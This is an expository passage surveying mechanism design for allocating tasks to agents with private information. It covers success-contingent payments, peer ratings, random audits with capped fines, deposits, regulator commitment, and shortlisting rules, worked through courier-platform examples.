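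Two recent papers study contracts that pay for success and charge nothing for failure. *MarketBench* (2026) uses a simple model in which two AI agents know better than the buyer whether they can solve a particular task. A market that uses this knowledge completes as many tasks as running both agents at once, without paying for duplicate work. In *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026), an agent decides whether to make an effort only after receiving the task and its contract. This paper assumes that types come from a given probability distribution, which Porter and colleagues do not need to assume.

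A requester may also see only an evaluator's verdict on the work. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction in which sellers compete to have their language model answer a query, and each reports the surplus it expects to create. A seller does best by reporting honestly, given its beliefs about how the evaluator will judge its answer. But the evaluator's acceptance doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, so a seller that is good at passing evaluations has an advantage.

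### Tasks that depend on each other

If the requester's value is the sum of the values of separate tasks, it can apply Porter and colleagues' rule to each task. But if the tasks are valuable only together, the rule can make the requester pay more than they are worth. Suppose a pair of tasks is worth 3 and one task alone is worth nothing. One agent can do the first task and another can do the second, both at no cost and without risk of failure. If either agent were absent, the total benefit would be zero, so the mechanism pays each of them 3, and the requester pays 6 for something worth 3.

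No other mechanism avoids this problem completely. An agent whose cost is 2 must receive at least 2, or it would not take part. An agent with no cost could claim a cost of 2, so it must also receive at least 2 to report honestly. The requester then pays at least 4 for a pair worth 3. Porter and colleagues conclude that with two or more agents and tasks, no mechanism can always make honesty a dominant strategy, choose the best allocation, and ensure that neither honest agents nor the requester expect to lose.

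The problem gets harder if one agent can start only after another has succeeded. In an example like one from Porter and colleagues, a parcel is worth 20 to the sender if it arrives. Courier X can carry it to a station, from which Y takes it to the customer. Each has a cost of 1 and a 50% chance of success. X could also use a direct route, with a cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Y receives 18 if the parcel arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't. If X's report is honest, Y can expect to gain 2.5. But if X actually has no chance of reaching the station, Y never gets the parcel and always pays 2. Y would do better to claim that it always fails, so that the mechanism chooses the direct route.

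Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy for Y. Porter and colleagues show that, in this setting, no mechanism can in general make honesty dominant without giving up efficiency or participation. Their mechanism is ex-post truthful, meaning that honesty is an agent's best choice if the others are honest, whatever their types are. Unlike the Bayes-Nash standard, this doesn't require agents to know how likely each type is.

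If the requester can observe each agent's cost after the work, it can limit these losses with a version of the compensation-and-bonus mechanism, which refunds each agent's cost and adds a small share of the total benefit achieved. That share may be negative. In the example with a task worth 210, a 1% share would give the winner 1.5 if it succeeded, and the winner would lose 0.6 instead of 170 if it failed. Porter and colleagues proved that this version is ex-post truthful even for tasks that depend on each other, and that the requester can keep almost all of the expected benefit. But these results depend on the requester observing costs correctly. If the winner could add 1 to its recorded cost, its refund would rise by 1 and its bonus would fall by only 0.01.

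### Why agents have to be risk neutral

These mechanisms pay agents for success and charge them for failure, and rely on the payments and charges averaging out. In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016) showed exactly when this works. Agents in their model report their chances of success and how much they value each possible allocation, and they may also care about who works with whom. The mechanism observes which agents complete their tasks, then pays each agent according to its effect on the others.

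They proved that this mechanism is ex-post truthful for all possible types if and only if agents are risk neutral about success. This means an agent's valuation must be linear in the probability that a task succeeds. For example, the agent must value a 50% chance of success exactly halfway between certain success and certain failure.

For example, suppose a customer values guaranteed delivery at 100, a 70% chance of delivery at 49, and a 50% chance at 25. Collecting the parcel herself is worth 40 to her, so a courier with no costs and a 50% chance of success should not get the job. But if the courier claims a 70% chance, it wins, then receives 100 − 40 = 60 if it succeeds and pays 40 if it fails, for an expected gain of 10. The lie is profitable because the courier's expected reward is based on a value of 50 for its 50% chance, which is worth only 25 to the customer.

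Zhao and colleagues show that for any customer who dislikes risk, there are some types of the other agents for which someone would gain by lying, but there isn't a profitable lie in every case.

Truthful reporting also depends on an agent's attitude to risk. Porter and colleagues' contractor would gain 19 on average, but it might not be able to afford a one-in-ten chance of losing 170. It could then understate its reliability to avoid winning, and the job would go to a less suitable agent.

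Zhao and colleagues also found that honest agents are willing to take part only if none of them dislikes an allocation in which it has no task. In their ridesharing example, Bob doesn't want Tom and Alice to travel together, because they might discuss a business idea that he shares with Alice. If an agent disliked an allocation that gave it no task, the mechanism might choose that allocation anyway and pay the agent nothing.

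### Agents that rate each other

An agent may not be the best judge of its own reliability. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore let agents rate each other, and the requester combines the ratings into a single estimate for each agent. In their example, two agents have no costs, the task is worth 1, and the requester averages the ratings.

| Who gives the rating | Agent 1's chance | Agent 2's chance |
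|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Agent 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

Agent 2 should win. But if the requester uses Porter and colleagues' payments, agent 1 can gain by giving agent 2 a rating of zero. This lowers agent 2's average to 30%, so agent 1 wins. To calculate the best losing score, the requester ignores the ratings the winner gave, which leaves only agent 2's 60% rating of itself. Agent 1 therefore expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, instead of nothing.

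Ramchurn and colleagues remove this incentive by paying the losers too. If the task succeeds, every agent receives the task's full value. The winner bears its own cost, and the winner's reported cost is deducted from what each loser receives. Each agent also pays an amount that doesn't depend on its own reports. Every agent then wants the task to go to whoever will create the most benefit, and badmouthing a better rival reduces an agent's own expected payment.

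In a variant where all ratings lie between 60% and 80%, the requester can set the fixed amount at 0.6. Each agent then receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, even if it did none of the work. If ratings can be as low as 30%, the requester has to lower the fixed amount to 0.3 so that every agent is willing to take part. It might then expect to pay out 1 in total for an 80% chance of completing a task worth 1. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that the requester could save money by calculating each agent's fixed amount from the other agents' reports, or by accepting that some agents will stay away.

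They proved that this mechanism is truthful and chooses the best allocation. Honesty is a dominant strategy if each agent takes the others' ratings at face value when judging the chance of success. Otherwise, the mechanism is only ex-post truthful. The proof places no restriction on how the requester combines the ratings. But Zhao and colleagues later found that in their more general model, the combined estimate must be linear in each rating when the others stay fixed, as averages and products are.

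### Jobs of uncertain length

Sometimes an agent doesn't know how long a job will take, so the time it spends on one job is weak evidence of whether its estimate was honest. *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time* (Conitzer and Vidali, 2014) studies a single job that the scheduler can pass from one machine to another. Each machine reports its chance of finishing in each unit of time it might run, given that it has not finished before. Running costs a machine 1 per unit. The scheduler observes how long each machine runs and which one finishes. If no machine's chance of finishing rises as it runs, the scheduler minimizes the expected running time by always using the machine most likely to finish in the next unit.

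| Machine | Chance in its first unit | Chance in each later unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |

Machines 1 and 2 each get one unit, and then machine 3 runs until it finishes. If the scheduler bases payments only on the reports, machine 1 can gain by claiming 50% for its first unit. The order stays the same, but the others now seem likely to have less work, and machine 1 gets the credit. It could also do no work and still collect its payment.

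In Conitzer and Vidali's preferred mechanism, only the machine that finishes the task is paid. It receives the expected time the other machines would still have needed, according to their reports. If machine 1 finishes in its first unit, it saves machines 2 and 3 an expected 4.5 units, so it receives 4.5. It has a 40% chance of finishing then, and running for that unit costs it 1, so its expected gain is 0.8. Claiming a 50% chance would change neither the payment nor the order. If machine 1 does no work, it cannot finish and receives nothing. Payments are never negative, but a machine that runs without finishing loses the cost of its time.

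The mechanism is ex-post truthful, and the proof again relies on risk neutrality. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because a machine may gain by lying if another machine misbehaves. Suppose machine 2 reports the chances in the table but does no work. If machine 1 is honest, it runs first and expects to gain 0.8, as before. If it claims only a 25% chance for its first unit, the scheduler runs machine 2 first. Machine 2 never finishes, so machine 1 still gets its turn. If machine 1 finishes, it now receives 5, the average time that machine 3 would need. Its expected gain rises to 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1. Conitzer and Vidali conjecture that under minimal assumptions, no mechanism for this problem can make honesty a dominant strategy.

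## Random checks and the size of the fine

Paying by results cannot keep a courier honest about its idle time, so the platform has to check such claims directly. Checks cost money, so the platform may prefer to check a few reports at random and fine any courier it catches lying.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose a lie gains a courier *g* if nobody discovers it. With probability *q*, the platform catches the lie, takes the task away and charges a fine *F*. The courier then expects (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* from lying. If honesty would have earned it nothing, the lie does not pay as long as

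*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

In the pickup auction, courier A gains 6 by falsely claiming to be on the spot. If the platform catches 50% of such lies, a fine of 6 is enough. At 10% the fine must be 54, and at 1% it must be 594.

The platform does not know the couriers' costs, so it has to set the fine high enough to deter the most profitable lie. Courier C would receive the same 12 as A for the same claim, but the job costs C only 5. C would therefore gain 7, and deterring the lie at a 10% check rate takes a fine of 63.

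A courier that would have earned *h* by being honest has more to lose by lying, so the fine only needs to be ((1 − *q*)*g* − *h*)/*q*. Courier B earns 2 honestly and 6 by lying, so a fine of 34 is enough when *q* is 10%.

Often the law, or the courier's bank balance, limits the fine. If the penalty cap is *x*, the platform has to catch lies with a probability of at least

(*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *x*).

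For A, a cap of 54 on the fine requires a checking rate of 10%, and a cap of 14 requires 30%. Under limited liability, where *x* is zero, the platform would have to catch every lie A might tell.

These figures assume that the platform checks before the courier does any work. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) calls this an ex-ante audit and a check after the allocation an ex-post audit. An ex-post audit comes too late to give the job to someone better placed, but a liar loses more. A has already spent 6 on the pickup and loses that 6 if the platform withholds the payment of 12. A 50% check rate is then enough without a fine.

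### Rare checks and enormous fines

In a truthful mechanism nobody lies, so nobody pays the fine. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, point out that a designer can therefore always choose the most severe penalty available. A harsher penalty makes lying less attractive and doesn't affect honest agents. By this reasoning, the platform should set a very large fine and rarely check reports.

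Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) proved in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* that random checks and fines can make honesty the best choice even for agents who cannot think through what the others might do. This requires that, from the moment an agent has to choose, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie. If the designer can check every agent, some combination of detection probabilities and fines achieves this for any rule. With high enough fines, the designer needs to check only a fixed number of agents on average, however many take part.

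With 1,000 couriers and one check on average, the fine for A's lie would be 5,994, though the pickup is worth at most 20. Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that anyone could enforce fines of the size their result needs. They also show that if some agents can't be checked, perhaps because they have no GPS logger, the number of agents the designer has to check can grow in proportion to the total, as it does in one problem about deciding whether to build a public project.

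The designer also cannot safely assume that nobody will ever pay the fine. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, list reasons why people misreport even when honesty is their best strategy: they make mistakes, do not see why honesty is in their interest, or cannot tell whether the designer is following its own rules. A courier that misreported because it misread the form would owe 5,994.

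### Rewards that a liar may lose

The platform can also deter lies by penalizing couriers it catches lying. In Caragiannis and colleagues' model, a liar keeps the outcome it obtained, but if the designer detects the lie, the liar forfeits its payment and may owe a fine. They proved that if every lie has some chance of detection and payments can be large enough, the designer can make any rule truthful. If there are infinitely many types, the chance of detection must also stay above some fixed positive number.

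The full theorem covers cases where some lies are undetectable. As with partial verification, payments fail only if the gains from some cycle of lies add up to more than zero, but here the cycle can include only lies that carry no risk of detection.

The proof starts with payments that deter undetectable lies. It then adds the same bonus to every payment, equal to the largest gain from any detectable lie divided by the smallest chance of detection. An agent that tells a detectable lie loses at least as much in expected bonus as it gains from the lie. An agent that tells an undetectable lie gets the same bonus as it would for telling the truth, so the original payments still deter it.

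The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the platform must pay the bonus to honest agents too. In the pickup auction, the largest gain from a lie is C's 7. If the platform catches each lie with a probability of at least 10%, a bonus of 70 is enough to make lying unprofitable. But it has to offer the bonus to all three couriers, including the two that do not get the job, so it pays 210 in bonuses for a pickup worth at most 20. Fines do not affect which rules are possible in this model, since a large enough bonus can also deter lying, but they greatly reduce what the platform has to pay.

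Bonuses cost the platform less if it decides whom to check, because it can reserve them for couriers it has checked and found honest. At a 10% check rate the bonus must be 63, but each honest courier receives it only one time in ten, so the average cost is 6.3 per courier. The total for all three couriers is still about 19, while the platform's net benefit from an honest auction is only 6. The saving disappears if the 10% is instead the chance that a detector used on every courier catches a lie, because every honest courier then passes the check and collects the bonus. Ferraioli and Ventre note that a detection probability can have either meaning.

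The requirement that detection probabilities stay away from zero matters for reports about time and distance, where small lies are hard to spot. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that can check a machine only once. Suppose the reported running time is 60 minutes, and the scheduler checks at a random moment between minutes 50 and 70. If the machine finishes at minute 55, there is a 25% chance that the scheduler finds it idle before minute 60. If it finishes at minute 50 or earlier, the chance is 50%. For a lie of a few seconds, the chance is close to zero.

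Honesty may still be possible in such cases, because small lies also gain little. Suppose each minute that B takes off its reported delay adds 1 to its payment and 5 percentage points to the chance of detection. A fine of 18 then deters lies of every size. If the chance of detection grew with the square of the lie instead, no fine would deter the smallest lies. With a fine of 100, B would still gain by understating its delay by less than about 12 seconds, which the platform could probably tolerate.

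Caragiannis and colleagues also found that one truthful payment scheme pays the least to every type. If two schemes both keep agents honest, so does a combined scheme that pays the lower of their two amounts for each report. An agent's honest payment then comes from one of the two original schemes. The agent had no profitable lie under that scheme, and the combined scheme pays no more for any lie. Repeating this leads to a single lowest scheme, which minimizes both the designer's average bill and the largest payment it might have to make.

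In their calculations, any fines go to a third party. They leave open what would change if the designer kept the money, and how the designer should spend a limited budget for checks.

### Checking higher claims more often

Meir and colleagues answer the budget question for one kind of problem. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it under supervision.

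A platform that pays couriers to stand by near a station has the same problem. Suppose a courier's presence is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how close the courier is to the station, and the platform wants to pay each courier that true value. Each courier wants as much pay as possible. One courier's pay does not reduce another's, unlike in a contest for a single task. A check always reveals the true value.

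Meir and colleagues require honesty to be a dominant strategy. An honest courier must never receive less than its true value, and no courier may end up with less than −*x*, where *x* is the penalty cap. Their mechanism uses a cutoff *c* (not a cost here):

- A courier that claims *c* or less receives *c*, and the platform does not check it.
- If a courier claims a value *t* above *c*, the platform checks it with probability (*t* − *c*)/(*t* + *x*). The courier receives *t* unless the check exposes a lie, in which case it pays *x*.

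With a cutoff of 0.2, the check rates are as follows.

| Claimed value | No fine (*x* = 0) | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 36% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 46% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 53% | 13% |

A courier that falsely claims *t* escapes the check with probability 1 − *q* and receives *t*. Otherwise it pays *x*. Its expected payment is

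(1 − *q*)*t* − *qx* = *t* − *q*(*t* + *x*) = *t* − (*t* − *c*) = *c*.

Every claim below the cutoff, and every false claim above it, therefore yields *c* on average. With no fine, for example, a false claim of 0.8 yields 0.8 a quarter of the time, an average of 0.2. An honest courier receives *c* or its true value, whichever is higher, so it cannot gain by lying. The check rate follows from the basic inequality when a lie is worth *t* and honesty is worth at least *c*.

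Meir and colleagues proved that no other mechanism that meets their requirements can do better on both checks and overpayment. Their argument takes any such mechanism and compares it with one of theirs:

1. Raise the penalty for every detected lie to the cap. This cannot make lying more attractive, and honest couriers receive what they did before.
2. Let *c* be the most that any liar can now expect to receive.
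3. Every honest courier must expect at least *c*, or it would lie. The mechanism therefore overpays couriers with values below *c* by at least as much as the cutoff mechanism does.
4. A courier that claims *t* and escapes a check must receive at least *t*, because it might be honest. A false claim of *t* is therefore worth at least (1 − *q*)*t* − *qx*. This cannot exceed *c*, so *q* must be at least (*t* − *c*)/(*t* + *x*).

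For any distribution of true values, the mechanism thus checks at least as often as the cutoff mechanism with the same *c* and overpays at least as much.

The cutoff *c* still has to be chosen. A higher cutoff means fewer checks but more overpaid couriers. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these averages.

| Cutoff | Average overpayment | Share checked, *x* = 0 | Share checked, *x* = 0.5 |
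|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows how much a modest fine reduces the checking required. Under limited liability, a platform that wants to pay everyone exactly has to check everyone if some couriers have a true value of zero. With a fine of 0.5, it can check fewer than half of all couriers.

Real populations are often easier to handle than an even spread of values. If nobody has a very low value, the platform can set the cutoff at the lowest value that occurs and overpay no one. Meir and colleagues illustrate this with American income tax brackets from 2013, where a value of 1 means owing no tax. With a cutoff of 0.6, auditing 30% of the population gives every taxpayer the right bill, even if the worst penalty is losing one's whole income. Raising the cutoff to 0.75, which caps the tax rate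 at 25%, cuts audits to 14.6% and gives away only 0.003 on average. With scores from the SAT, an American college admissions test, a teacher who checked 20% of students could keep average overgrading below 5% without any fines.

A designer that does not know the distribution can estimate it from the reports. To keep couriers from manipulating their own cutoffs, it calculates each courier's cutoff from the other couriers' reports. With *n* couriers, the average overpayment exceeds the target by at most 1/*n*, and the designer makes no more checks than if it had known the distribution.

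All of this depends on checks that detect even the smallest exaggeration and never flag an honest courier. With a GPS error of 50 meters, an honest courier would sometimes lose its pay.

### Which claims to leave unchecked

The cutoff mechanism ignores low claims because nobody gains by making them. In other settings people gain by claiming too little, so the designer can ignore high claims instead. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, study the sale of an asset such as a patent license, where only the winner learns how much income it brings. The seller can audit the winner, at a cost, and charge a payment that depends on that income. In the auction that earns the seller the most after auditing costs, the winner pays a fixed percentage of its income up to a cap, and the seller does not audit reports above the cap. A winner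 that reports income at or above the cap already owes the maximum, so an audit could not increase its payment. Higher bidders pay more in advance and get a lower cap.

The designer can also skip checking claims that don't affect the outcome. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, a group decides, without payments, whether to adopt a new policy. Each member can vote or make a specific claim about how much is at stake. In the best mechanism, the designer discounts each claim by the cost of checking it, and checks a claim only if it changes the decision. If the claim is false, the designer makes the decision it would have made without it. Similarly, a delivery platform need not check a courier's reported position if the courier would have won on the same terms without reporting it.

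This works less well if checks miss some lies. Members would then risk nothing by exaggerating, since at worst they would get the decision they would have faced anyway. The designer also has to check some claims that make no difference, and must limit how much influence any claim can have. If a check misses half of all lies, the member with the strongest case for the policy can be at most twice as likely to get its way as the supporter with the weakest case. Otherwise the weaker supporter would gain by exaggerating even if the designer checked its claim every time.

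### Providers that overstate their availability

Some false claims come to light when a provider fails to finish a job. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (Zang and Andrade, 2025) describes a market for computing time, which is lost if nobody uses it. Providers report their cost per period and how many periods their machine will be available. A provider that gets a job longer than its true availability cannot finish it, and Zang and Andrade assume that the market always detects this. The fine is larger than the most the job could pay, so a provider that overstates its availability loses money whenever it gets a job it cannot finish. If it only gets jobs short enough to finish, nobody discovers the lie, but the provider gains nothing from it.

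The fine does not stop providers from understating their availability, so the allocation rule must. One rule gives each job to the provider with the shortest availability that is still long enough. This fills as many jobs as possible, but it rewards understatement. In Zang and Andrade's example, the posted price is 5 per period and a job takes two periods. One provider is available for two periods at a cost of 3 each, and another for four periods at a cost of 1 each. If both report truthfully, the first gets the job. If the second claims to be available for only two periods, the two are tied, and the second may win and gain 8.

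Zang and Andrade instead give the job to the cheapest provider that is available for long enough. That provider receives the next-cheapest eligible provider's cost, or the posted price if that is lower. Under this rule, understating availability only disqualifies a provider from longer jobs and never moves it up the queue. This makes honesty a dominant strategy for providers that want to be matched as soon as possible. But a cheap provider with a long window may take a short job and leave nobody for a long job that arrives later. In the worst case, the market fills only half as many jobs as under the first rule.

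In Zang and Andrade's proof, a liar receives its payment and then owes the fine, so the fine has to be at least *g*/*q*, where *g* is the gain from lying and *q* is the probability of detection. If detection is certain, the fine only has to equal the gain. If the market caught only half of the false claims, the fine would have to be at least twice the gain, and if it caught 10%, at least ten times.

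### Deposits

A fine deters nobody if the platform cannot collect it. A courier that owes 54 may close its account and open another under a different name. The platform can prevent this by taking a deposit before the courier reports.

Zang and Andrade use deposits to find out which provider is fastest. The cheapest eligible providers each lock up a deposit larger than the most the job could pay, then say how long they would take. The provider that quotes the shortest time gets the job, and it loses its entire deposit if its actual time differs from its quote by more than a set tolerance. The deposit does not depend on the quote, so a provider cannot reduce the amount at risk by changing its quote. A provider that quotes too short a time loses more than it earns, and one that quotes too long a time only makes itself less likely to win. The proof assumes that providers can predict their own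 times to within the tolerance, and a provider that misses it through an honest mistake also loses its deposit.

A deposit just above the value of the job is enough in this scheme because the market always detects when the work is finished. With random checks, the deposit would have to be much larger. To deter A at a 10% check rate, the platform would have to hold 54 for a job that pays 12, which would exclude couriers without that much cash. In practice, the penalty may be capped at the largest deposit that the poorest courier the platform wants to keep can afford.

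The deposit can also depend on the claim. *Optimal Auction Design with Deferred Inspection and Reward* (Alaei, Belloni and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that allocates an item based on reported values and takes those values as deposits. The seller then inspects the buyers' true values and rewards those that reported honestly. A buyer that exaggerates its value pays a larger deposit and gets no reward, while one that understates it pays a smaller deposit but also loses the reward. Alaei and colleagues found the best such mechanism for any known distribution of values, assuming inspection is free. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) studies similar schemes for a designer that does not know the distribution exactly.

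### Will the designer really check?

If the fines work, every courier is honest and the checks never find a lie. The platform could then save money by skipping the checks, but couriers that expect it to do so have a reason to lie. Erlanson and Kleiner acknowledge that their mechanism relies on the designer committing to costly checks that will never expose a lie.

A platform that decides case by case whether to check a claim will do so only if the claim is likely enough to be false. A's lie reduces the platform's net benefit from 6 to 0, so catching it before the award saves 6. If a check costs 0.60, it is worthwhile only if at least 10% of such claims are false. So a platform that hasn't committed to random checks will keep making them only if some couriers keep lying.

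Random checks are also hard to promise credibly. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, notes that outsiders may not see how much effort an inspector makes, and that a court would struggle to tell whether someone had kept a promise to inspect at random. His example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can commit to emission standards because they are law but cannot commit to auditing a fixed share of firms because Congress sets its budget every year.

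In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm that knows better than the regulator how cleanly it can operate. The firm can shut down or leave if the limit is too strict. A regulator that could commit to everything would inspect some firms at random and reward those that had told the truth with a laxer limit than it would otherwise choose. This reward is like the bonus for couriers that pass a check. Ahmadzadeh cites 1987 work by Border and Sobel, which gives examples in which the best contracts combine large rewards with infrequent inspections. But such rewards need commitment too, because once the regulator has confirmed how clean a firm can be, it would rather impose the stricter limit.

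If the regulator can commit to the limits but not to inspections, its best rule is to always inspect after some reports and never after others. To make the inspections credible, it commits to a limit so strict, for reports that call for an inspection, that the firm will refuse it unless the inspection takes place. Skipping the inspection would save its cost but lose the whole benefit of the firm's operation. Random inspection cannot improve on this, because the regulator would be willing to randomize only if it did equally well by inspecting every time, and inspecting every time also leaves firms with less to gain from lying.

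A delivery platform could copy this by announcing that it gives a job to a courier that claims to be within six minutes only after checking the claim. If the platform skipped the check on B, it would have to give the pickup to A and would keep 3 instead of 6, so it has a reason to check B as long as a check costs less than 3. But the platform then has to check the leading courier every time that courier makes such a claim, and so gives up the savings that random checks were supposed to bring.

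Ahmadzadeh leaves reputation out of the model, but notes that it may help a regulator keep its promises when it deals with many firms. A platform that handles thousands of pickups a day has a similar reason to keep checking, provided couriers would notice if it stopped.

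## Competition for one task when penalties are capped

The cutoff mechanism paid each courier separately, so the number of other couriers taking part did not affect any of them. It does matter when they all want the same task, because each extra rival lowers an honest courier's chance of winning and makes lying more tempting.

Suppose a platform has one 30-day post to fill at a station. The wage is fixed, and the award involves no payment. Each courier has a suitability between 0 and 1, known only to itself, which depends on how close to the station it is normally based. The platform wants to give the post to the most suitable courier, but every courier wants it.

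### Why the highest report cannot simply win

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2016) studies a designer who learns how suitable the winner is only after the award, and can then take away a fraction *c* of what the winner gains. If the platform needs six days of a 30-day job to find out where the courier is really based, and then dismisses it, *c* is 0.8. This cap is tighter than limited liability, under which a liar could lose its whole reward. The fraction can also include the chance of discovery. A platform that catches 80% of liars before they start work has the same *c*, because a liar keeps 20% of the gain on average.

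Suppose there are two couriers, each equally likely to have any suitability between 0 and 1, and the platform appoints the one that reports the higher number. If the other courier is honest, a courier with a suitability of 0.1 wins 10% of the time by telling the truth. If it claims 1, it always wins and keeps 20% of the gain, which is better. So every courier with a suitability below 0.2 claims 1.

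An honest courier at 0.3 loses to these liars as well as to better couriers, and wins only 10% of the time. If it claims 1, it wins 90% of the time, allowing for ties, and keeps a fifth of the gain. That is worth as much as an 18% chance of the post, so it lies too. The same reasoning then applies to everyone below 0.38, then to everyone below 0.54, and after a few more rounds everyone claims 1. The platform then chooses at random and penalizes almost every winner.

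### How often the least suitable courier must win

Write *P*(*x*) for the chance that a courier reporting *x* wins when the others are honest, *P*_max for the highest such chance, and *v* for the gain from the post. An honest courier expects *v* *P*(*x*). The best lie is the report most likely to win, and it yields (1 − *c*) *v* *P*_max. Honesty is therefore a courier's best choice if

*P*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *c*) *P*_max for every *x*.

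The gain *v* cancels out, so the platform does not need to know how much each courier wants the post. A good rule gives more suitable couriers a better chance, so the condition is hardest to meet for the least suitable courier, who must win at least 1 − *c* times as often as the most suitable one.

The platform can give weak couriers a chance by picking a courier at random when every report is below 0.4. Otherwise, the highest report wins. A courier that claims 1 is still certain to win, so with *c* at 0.8 the lie is worth a 20% chance of the post.

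| Couriers | Least suitable courier's chance if honest | Value of claiming 1 | Does it lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.4² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.053 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4³ ÷ 4 = 0.016 | 0.2 | Yes |

With two couriers, the chance is exactly enough to keep them honest. With three, the same rule fails, even though the penalty and the quality of the check haven't changed. The rule also fails if the couriers only believe there is a third, because it is truthful only in the Bayes-Nash sense.

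### Two thresholds for a few couriers

With three couriers, the platform could raise the threshold to about 0.775, and the least suitable courier would again win 20% of the time. But the platform would then choose at random in 46% of cases, and the winner's average suitability would be 0.66. The platform does better if it also makes the top claims less valuable.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that the best rule for a small number of agents has two thresholds. If any couriers are above the upper threshold, the platform picks one of them at random. If there are none, the highest report between the thresholds wins. If everyone is below the lower threshold, the platform again picks at random. An earlier version, *Mechanism Design with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Punishments* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2014), calls the top group "superstars" and puts the bottom group on a waiting list.

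When suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their equations for the lower threshold *L* and upper threshold *U* with *n* couriers become

*L*^(*n* − 1) = (1 − *c*)(1 + *U* + … + *U*^(*n* − 1))

and

(1 − *c*)*L*² = (1 − *U*)².

The first equation gives the least suitable courier exactly the chance it needs. The second balances the harm from random choice at the two ends. For two couriers and a *c* of 0.8, the thresholds are 0.37 and 0.84, and the winner's average suitability is 0.658. The single threshold of 0.4 gives 0.656, so capping the top claims makes little difference here. For three couriers, the thresholds are 0.66 and 0.70, and the winner's average suitability is 0.691, clearly better than an average of 0.66.

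### A random shortlist for many couriers

The thresholds move closer together as the number of couriers, *n*, grows. If they stayed fixed, a courier claiming to be above the upper threshold would win at least 1/*n* of the time, while the chance that all its rivals are below the lower threshold would shrink exponentially. Once the thresholds meet, the platform has to let some weak couriers compete with strong ones.

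In the example, this happens with four couriers. The platform sets a single bar at 0.69 and asks each courier whether it is above or below. It shortlists every courier that says "above" and each courier that says "below" with probability 10.6%, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it picks at random from all four. A courier above the bar wins 56% of the time and one below it wins 11% of the time, which gives the required ratio of one fifth.

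The average suitability of the winner is now 0.691, less than 0.001 higher than with three couriers, and it stays there however many more apply. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that such a ceiling always exists. For suitability spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is

1/(1 + √(1 − *c*)).

A platform that can take away only half of the gain cannot get above 0.586. The limit rises to 0.909 if it can take away 99%.

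A platform with ten applicants would therefore lose nothing by discarding six at random and using the rule for four. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention stories on job-search forums about personnel departments that similarly throw away some applications unread.

The shortlisting probability of 10.6% is right only for four couriers. A platform that is unsure how many rivals the couriers expect could shortlist those below the bar with probability 1 − *c*, here 20%. A liar then gets onto the shortlist five times as often as an honest courier but keeps only a fifth of the gain, and the honest courier also has a chance if the shortlist is empty, so honesty is a dominant strategy. This rule lowers the winner's average suitability by about 0.03 with four couriers and by less than 0.001 with ten.

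All these rules sometimes appoint couriers the platform would rather not employ. Suppose suitability is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and a courier at 0 is worth the same as an empty post. A quarter of couriers are then suitable, averaging 0.5, and the rest average −1.5. The platform has to appoint each unsuitable courier at least a fifth as often as each suitable one. Even at that minimum, its gain per applicant is proportional to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and its loss to 0.2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.225. It therefore does best to leave the post empty, even if a thousand couriers apply.

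### Checks before the award

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a designer who can check an agent before the award, at a cost, and turn it away if it lied. The platform could always check the courier with the highest report. Couriers then have no reason to lie, because a liar can win only by sending the highest report, which the platform checks. Suppose there are two couriers and a check costs 0.08 in units of suitability. The better courier has an average suitability of 0.667, so the platform gets an average of 0.587 after subtracting the cost of the check.

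Ben-Porath and colleagues improve on this in steps:

1. If the highest report is below 0.08, the platform skips the check, which would cost more than the courier is worth, and leaves the post empty.
2. Instead of leaving it empty, the platform gives the post to someone at random, since any courier is better than none.
3. Instead of choosing at random, it always gives the post to A in this case. It can then also skip the check when A is the only one to report more than 0.08, because A would have got the post anyway.
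4. It raises the threshold from 0.08 to the best level.

The result is a favored-agent mechanism. The designer subtracts the cost of checking each agent from the value that agent reports. If no agent other than the favored one has a net reported value above a threshold, the favored agent gets the task without a check. Otherwise the designer checks the agent with the highest net reported value, which may be the favored agent, and gives it the task if it told the truth.

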